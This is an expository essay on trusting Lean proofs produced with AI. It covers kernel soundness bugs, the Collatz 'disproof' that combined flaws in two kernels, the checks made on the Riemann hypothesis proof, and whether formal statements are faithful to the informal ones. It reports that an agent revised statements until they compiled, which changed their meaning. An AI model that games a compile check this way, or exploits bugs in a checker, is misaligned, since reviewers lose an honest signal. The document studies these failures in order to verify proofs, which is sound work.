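Other steps are calculations. The theorem `10007 * 20011 = 200250077` has the one-word proof `rfl`, the principle that everything equals itself. The kernel multiplies the numbers on the left, gets the number on the right, and accepts the proof. Large proofs consist of many routine steps of these kinds.

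### An untrusted prover

People rarely write long terms by hand. They call tactics, which are small programs that search for a suitable term, or they ask an AI model. Neither has to be reliable, because if a tactic has a bug or a model produces an invalid step, the resulting term will have the wrong type and the kernel will reject it. The term is a certificate in the sense of the previous section, and the kernel checks it the same way whoever or whatever produced it. This is why it isn't circular for one program to check another's work.

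A proof can certify a claim about every input, such as the claim that a program has no errors. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of the Lean language, described in *Lean* (2026) how a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean. The converted code passed the library's tests, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input.

A reader must still trust the axioms, the kernel, the software that turns the kernel into a running program, and the machine. Lean proofs normally rest on at most three axioms. One allows two propositions that imply each other to count as equal. Another allows a proof to pick a member from any type that has one, without saying how. The third allows related objects to count as the same object, as 1:00 and 13:00 do on a clock face. Authors can add other axioms, including false ones, but Lean has a command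 that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the proof has gaps filled with the placeholder `sorry`.

The list of axioms describes a particular proof rather than the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depended on two of Lean's three standard axioms under one release and on all three under the next. The file and its meaning had not changed, but the newer release had found a different proof in its library for one step.

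The kernel is itself a program that someone has to compile and run. Even a correctly written kernel could return a wrong answer because of a compiler bug, a fault in the library that multiplies large numbers, or corrupted memory. Someone who wanted to pass off a false theorem could therefore look for a flaw in the software or hardware instead of in the mathematics.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI and without any `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). A bug that lets a checker accept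 a false theorem is called a soundness bug.

The bug concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if it occurs inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel temporarily transforms such a definition into a group of types that refer to one another. ammkrn's *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* describes this step in detail. A parameter of the type that did not appear in any of the fields vanished during the transformation, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

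Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the outer layers of the software check the same expression before passing it to the kernel. Kumar's proof bypassed those layers and sent the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura said the fault was in the implementation, not the underlying theory.

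The usual protection against such faults is to check the proof again with an independently written kernel. But the false disproof had also passed one of these, nanoda, which is written in Rust. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean report, and Kumar's copy was slightly older. The proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel never checked. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

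In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. To make such checks possible, Lean has to store whole proofs, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same time as the first. He prefers an older design in which the programming language lets only the rules of inference create theorems, so the system doesn't need to store proofs.

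De Moura answered that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users need current versions of both. An up-to-date nanoda already had the missing check. So the episode is weaker evidence against extra kernels than Paulson's comparison suggests, although his point about the historical record stands. It does show that one cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two checkers. If each wrongly accepted one random proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept one in a million. But someone looking for a false proof that passes both can deliberately combine their flaws, and AI models have become good at finding flaws. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike that year of bugs in Lean's kernel, in its other checkers and in other proof assistants. He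 had not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without someone asking it to.

Adding more kernels helps only up to a point, so Breitner set out to build one that was proven never to accept a contradiction. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote both the program, called con-leche, and the proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains the guarantee that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements are true. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the new kernel still depends partly on the old one.

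The proof covers con-leche's method but not the compiler that turns it into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the program into Rust, and a further proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug could now affect both programs only if it occurred in two unrelated compilers. Since October 2026, a single Lean command has been able to check a proof with all these kernels and with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

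### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in all, with no conventional paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

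Eight days earlier, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. Does the theorem written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Will the code compile? Is that theorem really the one the code proves? And does the proof get through only because of a kernel bug? On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour and certified it as correct.

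The first question was easier than it often is, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. How people establish that a formal statement matches the intended one is a separate problem. Compiling the code mostly required computing power. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it on the day of the release, and by the next day dozens of people had compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

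The third question arises because millions of lines could include one that redefines a word in the theorem and makes the theorem trivially true. A program called Comparator guards against this. A trusted person first writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. According to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user then lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. Comparator tests whether the submitted files prove exactly those theorems using only those axioms. For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge file imported only Mathlib. A second, independently written program made the same comparison and got the same result.

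The search for kernel bugs required the most tools. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The five main theorems, which include the corresponding statement for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, though Sutherland had to raise its limit on computing steps for five of them. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one of its types, which a newer con-leche did support.

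The extra checks mattered because Sutherland had compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1. Two months earlier, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown that version marking a bogus proof as checked, so its acceptance alone would not have shown that the proof was valid. The external kernels also worked on an inert export, a plain record of the proof that malicious code in the source files could not affect. This is an advantage of the stored proofs that Paulson considers dead weight.

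Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, compiled the files, listed the axioms, ran every file through Lean's kernel again and then used nanoda. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four checks finished without errors. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose proof they were checking. This is not a serious weakness, because both published their logs and other people also ran the checks.

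Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This particular proof would also have to trigger those bugs. Most of the external kernels read the output of the same export program, so a fault in that program could affect several of them. But the kernels check whatever proof they receive, so a faulty export could mislead them only by changing the theorem's statement. The lean4lean checker read the compiled files instead of the export.

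On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the short edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it after a five-hour run. His university's machines did not allow the usual sandbox, which isolates unknown code so that it can't do damage, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The short edition reworks the original proof, so it is not independent evidence, as a different argument would be, but it does reduce the chance that the original passed because of an accident hidden by its length.

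### Enough memory to check

Sutherland's page gives the commands for repeating the comparison and the checks, but Sutherland warns that running them takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Con-leche alone needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32.

Buzzard had run into this problem when Anthropic asked him to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had completed a proof in the 1990s, and Anthropic had written a proof in 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard downloaded the code into a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete all his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine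 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, though a sceptic could object that Anthropic had supplied the computer used to check its own work.

Longer proofs take more computation to check. De Moura lists a project of more than 50 million lines, and people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external kernels will not scale to developments of that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

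### Friedman's objection

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, objected to people treating the problems as solved on the same day. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman starts from Descartes' rule of accepting nothing until one is entirely convinced of it. He adds the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who believes only what they are compelled to. Lean automates the skeptic's role, so a mathematician who reads only the verdict has not taken part in the dialogue and, by Descartes' standard, doesn't yet know that the theorem is true.

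The natural reply is that readers can test a Lean proof themselves instead of relying on an authority's reputation. Anyone who doubts the verdict on the Riemann hypothesis can download the exported proof and run a checker. If they distrust that checker, they can choose another (Breitner counts 36 in a public collection) or, with enough skill, write their own.

Few people will do any of this, and those who do will mostly run programs they have not read. So Friedman is right that, for nearly everyone, belief in the theorem rests on other people's word. But this was already true of mathematics. Mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never worked through, and the experts they rely on make mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician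 had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. A sign error has also led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which came with Lean code.

A verdict that strangers have reproduced with several kernels is a better reason to believe a theorem than a referee's approval. Friedman also cares about the understanding mathematicians gain when they test a claim against their own mental pictures of it, which no verdict supplies.

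### Answers that carry a proof

A patient, a taxpayer or a passenger in a self-driving car often has to rely on a machine's answer without being able to follow its reasoning. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* that an AI system return a machine-checkable proof with its answer, which they call proof-carrying output. This extends the older idea of proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules.

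An authority such as a tax office first publishes a predicate φ, a test that takes the input x and the AI's answer y and always returns 1 or 0. The answer complies if φ(x, y) = 1. Suppose a tax rule exempts the first 10,000 of income and taxes the rest at 20%. For an income of 45,000, an answer of 7,000 complies and 6,500 does not. The AI supplies a proof of compliance, and the user runs an independent checker on it. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the checker's version in a ledger that nobody can later alter. The proof stays private unless there is an audit.

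Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculations, for the behaviour of autonomous vehicles and for explaining recommendations. The method covers rules about a limited range of things, such as every item on a tax return, and rules about measurements over a limited time, such as one requiring a car to brake within half a second whenever the gap ahead falls below ten metres. A machine can always determine whether an answer complies with these rules. Proofs in general can also cover claims about infinitely many things. The prime number theorem is one such claim and has a proof that a machine can check, but no procedure can settle every claim of that kind.

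If φ always returns an answer, the user could compute it directly. For a tax return, that may be no harder than checking a proof, so the proof may add little. A proof saves work when φ takes a lot of computation. Otherwise the main benefit is the ledger, which stops anyone from later denying what the system answered and which rule it followed. Avni and colleagues present this record as their main contribution to security.

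The method excludes free-form prose, so an essay, a diagnosis in ordinary words or a piece of advice cannot carry such a proof unless someone first turns its claims into exact statements. The proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are true or that the published rule is correct. If the taxpayer's real income was 60,000, the proof for 45,000 is still valid. If the tax office left an exemption out of φ, the checker will still accept a calculation that follows φ, even though the resulting tax is wrong.

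## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A first attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might look like this:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In his Xena Project post, Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. In this version, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

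A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one. The kernel doesn't test for this, so a person or another tool has to.

### True, but not what anyone meant

Buzzard's misstatement would soon cause trouble, because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistranslation that happens to be true can go unnoticed for much longer. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, reaches a highest value somewhere. In a faithful translation, there is some x in the interval such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the interval. If the translator swaps the order of x and y, the statement becomes "for every y there is some x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is true of any function, since x can be y itself, and Lean will accept the one-line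 proof.

The order of quantifiers also matters in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took Thomas Hales and his collaborators years of careful work. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales's version bounds the density inside a large sphere of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, cite a 2017 observation by N. Scharf that the constant c may depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one constant for every packing. The consequences are mild because, for any single packing, c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, so the density in the limit is at most 74% either way. But the weaker version gives no usable bound at a radius of 1,000, because c could be a million.

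Library conventions can also change what a statement means. Lean's functions return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib must assign values where mathematicians would leave an expression undefined. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists examples such as 2/0 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean translation of the fact that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

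### The regress argument

The argument that machines can't settle such questions began with computer programs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which mathematicians read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They said that formal verifications of programs are so long and unreadable that nobody would do this with them, so people could not trust them in the same way. Kallel and El Louadi think that proof assistants have since shown that mechanical checking is worthwhile, but that De Millo and his co-authors were right that a proof nobody reads doesn't convince anyone.

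The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to that last point. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct when even Levent Alpöge did not fully understand it. But many people had read the theorem's statement, so in this case the social process had moved from the proof to the statement.

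In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more precise objection. Formal verification establishes relations among formal objects, and the match between a formal object and something outside the formal system is not a relation of that kind. Fetzer was concerned with the behaviour of physical machines. Kallel and El Louadi apply his point to the content of a mathematical question, which mathematicians pass on through papers, seminars and examples. They separate three layers of verification: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement is faithful, and whether the result is new and important. In their view a machine can check only the first. Their argument about faithfulness runs as follows:

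1. To check mechanically that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q, a machine needs both in formal form.
2. Q is informal, so someone has to supply a formal version of it, S′.
3. Comparing S with S′ can show that the two agree, but not that S′ expresses Q.
4. Whether S′ expresses Q is the original question again, and adding another formal version S″ only repeats it.
5. The chain can therefore end only when a person judges, unaided, that some formal object means the informal thing.

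Premise 1 holds if the machine has to prove that S is faithful, but it fails for a language model that compares the English sentence with the Lean statement and returns a verdict without a proof. Such a model is a fixed procedure and needs no S′. Kallel and El Louadi discuss a related case, systems that researchers score against pairs of informal and formal statements. They object that people fixed those pairs in advance, so a good score can't certify a translation that nobody has yet judged. But a human expert's record on past statements can't certify a new translation either, and it is still the main reason to trust the expert's judgement. The argument rules out a procedure that can prove a statement faithful, but not one that becomes good at recognising faithful statements. People would still set the standard, because a faithful statement is one that matches what they meant.

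### Checks on a translation

One way to test a definition is to prove facts that ought to follow from it. Someone who defines "prime" can confirm that 7 satisfies the definition and that 1 does not. Buzzard gives a large example, the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom had misdefined one of the 26 exceptional groups, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not reveal a definition that admitted extra groups to the list, because that error would only make the theorem easier to prove.

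Mohammad and Sheikh automate this kind of test. A language model generates probes from the English sentence: some statements that should follow from it or imply it, and some that should not. Another model translates the probes into Lean, which then tests how the candidate formal statement relates to each one. On a benchmark of deliberately altered statements, the method detected 89.6% of the errors while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful statements. A language-model judge detected 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate.

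The method still depends on a model to interpret the English correctly. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that matching consequences guarantee equivalence, but the proof assumes that the probes include a correct formal version of the original sentence, which is the S′ of the regress. The test also passed a faulty translation of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective". This theorem means that if a map between groups respects their operations and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. That makes the statement false, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat the replacement as a harmless-looking change of convention that probes can't detect. One counterexample is the map from the natural numbers under addition to the natural numbers under "take the larger" that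 sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. It sends only 0 to 0, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. A probe about this map would have exposed the error.

Machines can sometimes prove that a translation is wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the formal version of a true theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on five collections of Lean problems used to evaluate AI provers. In about 10,000 problems, counting different editions of the same collection separately, the checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with machine-checked proof of a defect. Half of the 398 were problems that one collection had declared as axioms, so a prover could solve each one by citing it.

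These checkers are good at spotting hazards such as an unguarded division by zero, but they can't detect when the translator has left out part of the question. Language models can look for such omissions. On 92 selected problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Sometimes a prover reveals a flaw in the formal statement by accident. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list, and people noticed only afterwards that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended.

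Another check is to have two people formalize a theorem independently and then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. This catches mistakes that only one of them made. But logical equivalence alone is too weak a test, because any two proven theorems imply each other, since one can prove either while ignoring the other. By this standard, the extreme value theorem is equivalent to its trivial counterpart and to 1 + 1 = 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore required each proof to use the statement it started from. They certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent, and a limited search left the other 70 undecided. All the translations came from variants of a single AI agent, so two matching versions could contain the same misreading.

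Translators can also avoid writing definitions by using those in a vetted library, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But for the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts, and a proposed Lean statement depends on over 10,000 lines of additional code. A statement that uses only standard definitions can still be wrong, as in the false version of Fermat's theorem.

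All these methods reduce the need for human judgement, but none replaces it. One expert's reading of a definition in Mathlib can serve thousands of theorems, and a proof of equivalence lets one reading cover two statements. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using their test to decide what experts should review first. Experts can also be wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In another, Lean confirmed two errors in translations that most of the reviewers had called faithful.

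### How often translations go wrong

Mohammad and Sheikh found that a leading translation system produced unfaithful statements 19.4% of the time on expert-labelled examples and 19% of the time in a pilot study of graduate-level analysis. Zhang and colleagues found a higher rate on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% had translations that both language-model judges accepted. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but did not pass both judges, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

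Part of the trouble came from letting the agent see compiler errors and try again. On its own, this feedback raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127, so the number that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76. Compiling is a proxy for a good translation, and an agent that revises its code until it compiles may change the statement's meaning.

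Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced compiling statements for 94% and 96% of the same textbook material without any tools. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these statements, but a closer review by two other AI models attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. When translators improve and the judge does not, a larger share of its rejections should be mistaken. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10% of correct translations and 10% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 wrong translations and 70 correct ones. If only ten are wrong, it rejects nine wrong translations and 99 correct ones.

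So the 19% rate is probably out of date for textbook mathematics, though nobody knows by how much. The textbooks are public, so the new models may have trained on them. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations, and nobody reviewed the ones GPT-5.2 had accepted.

A much larger project shows the risk of leaving the review to machines. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the faithfulness checks. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users' reactions. One user examined a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements done, and concluded that not one was accurate.

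A Lean file can also be correct but omit the paper's main result. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, Buzzard counts 290 with accompanying Lean theorems, and in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

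### 223 lines on Connes's conjecture

By 1 August 2026, OpenAI had published ten results on long-standing problems, each with a complete Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel therefore needs to read only about a quarter of one percent of the code to judge whether the statements are faithful.

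But those short files contain 218 definitions of their own, supporting 38 theorem statements. The file for a result on the difficulty of the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own version of NP. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean must compare each of these with its standard meaning. OpenAI describes the whole development in its records as "agent-reviewed". This suggests that no human expert checked the statements, though Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that it doesn't prove this.

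Kallel and El Louadi argue that such readers are now the bottleneck. If the experts in a field have *H* hours a month to spare and each statement takes *a* hours to check, they can check *H*/*a* statements a month, however many the machines produce. They say that nothing drives *a* towards zero, but they recommend using library definitions wherever possible, which would lower *a* considerably.

One of the ten results led to a dispute. The mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups are determined by an algebra built from them, the group von Neumann algebra. These groups must have property (T), a kind of rigidity, and every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates, where the conjugates of g are the elements hgh⁻¹. OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample. Within a day, a critique alleged that the groups in the counterexample fail the condition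 on conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-written, and its author's institution appeared to exist only as a website.

By 28 August at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples to the conjecture were circulating, and some people were asking language models who was right. According to Kallel and El Louadi, no qualified specialist had publicly explained what the 223-line Lean statement means. They contrast this with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, for which five mathematicians published a shortened, human-verified version on the day of the announcement. But the other August results had the same recorded review, and Kallel and El Louadi report no comparable dispute about them, so the lack of a human reader can't fully explain the dispute.

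Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics. According to their description of the file, the formal statement includes the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. They regard it as an open question whether the lemmas used to establish this condition apply to the groups in the construction. But applying those lemmas is a step in the proof, and the kernel would reject a lemma applied to the wrong kind of group. The critique could therefore be right about a construction described in prose, but refuting the Lean theorem would require finding a fault in the kernels.

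It remains open whether the Lean theorem's other definitions are faithful. For example, property (T) concerns all the ways a group can act on certain infinite-dimensional spaces, but the file's definition covers only spaces at the same level of Lean's hierarchy of types as the group. This restriction looks harmless because, for a countable group, any action that violates property (T) contains a smaller one that also violates it and fits within that level. An expert can supply this argument, and Lean could check it, but someone first has to notice that the restriction needs justifying.

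### Phrases that refer to nothing

The regress would arise even if every mathematical sentence were clear. Bastounis and colleagues make a separate argument based on definitions that may not refer to anything. In their example, a textbook contains a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and p is one of them. The textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x_k, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

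The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. A careless translator can hide this by using a Mathlib function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. N then becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that does not exist under the textbook's definition.

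Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every such polynomial whether N exists. Equations with nine unknowns can encode any computation, so that a solution exists exactly when a given program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always determine whether N exists.

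Bastounis and colleagues also show that the difficulty of faithful translation has no upper bound. A machine can solve the halting problem in the limit by answering "never stops" and changing its answer if the program stops. Deciding whether N exists takes two such limits, one inside the other, and definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" can take any larger number. They call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", meaning harder than any problem that some fixed number of limits can solve.

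The theorem assumes that the translator always answers, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none is possible, and that its answer is correct for every polynomial and every number of layers. It does not apply to a translator that may reply "I don't know", or to one that writes the hidden assumption into the statement, as in "a smallest such n exists, and r has this property". Lean will compile that statement whether or not it is true, just as it compiles the false version of Fermat's theorem.

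Whoever has to prove the sentence must then answer the hard question. This matters if the goal is to translate a whole textbook, proofs included, but in that case a failure to prove that N exists would reveal a gap in the book. Mathematicians have no general method for such questions either. The theorem rules out an infallible translator of all mathematics, but it leaves open how often a good translator will make mistakes on the papers people actually write.

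### Two proofs for Navier–Stokes

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without following the written proof it was meant to formalise. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The written proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

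This can happen whenever success means getting Lean to accept a proof of the theorem. If a system finds a gap in the written argument, it will do better to look for another argument than to translate the gap. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to confirm that the translation was faithful.

The most prominent case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a written proof and a Lean proof that a flow can break down in finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions,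 and that OpenAI's result covers the two that amount to a disproof. In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the two proofs and described two mismatches in detail. One concerns a lemma that bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses up to m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem gives a weaker bound that uses up to m + 5. The paper's version depends on a sum whose terms shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean version uses the inverse fourth power. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the Lean proof, but proving it does not confirm the paper's bound.

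The other mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of the difference between two flows, while the bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The arguments also differ, and neither bound can simply replace the other. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

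Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations allow a breakdown, but a mathematician who hopes to reuse a lemma from the paper can't rely on that proof in the same way, so the paper needs ordinary review.

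Understanding AI reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result. In their 79-page paper, a fluid that starts out calm reaches infinite speed with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times, the pair stated in their repository in late November that they had yet to release a numerical certificate on which the proof depends, and without which outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

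## Scoring a scientific theory by fit, brevity and prediction

A proof can settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a flow to break down, but not whether real water obeys them. Scientists also generally can't prove a theory of nature from first principles. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

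Once somebody has written a theory as a formula or a program, a machine can check whether it agrees with existing data, how accurately it predicts data that its author didn't use, and how short it is.

Agreement with existing data is a weak requirement. A polynomial of degree nine or less can pass exactly through any ten measurements taken at different times, but it will usually be badly wrong about the eleventh. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reviews symbolic regression, the automated search for formulas that fit data. Search programs traditionally keep the most accurate formula of each length, counted in symbols. Desmond objects that this method doesn't specify how much an extra symbol must improve accuracy to justify including it.

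### Description length

One remedy is to measure accuracy and simplicity in the same unit. Imagine sending a set of data to someone as a string of bits. The sender can first state a theory and then send only what the theory leaves open. The description length is the total number of bits:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the theory H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D given that theory. In an efficient code, an outcome that the theory gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the data take fewer bits when the theory gives them a higher probability. The best theory has the smallest total, L(H) + L(D|H).

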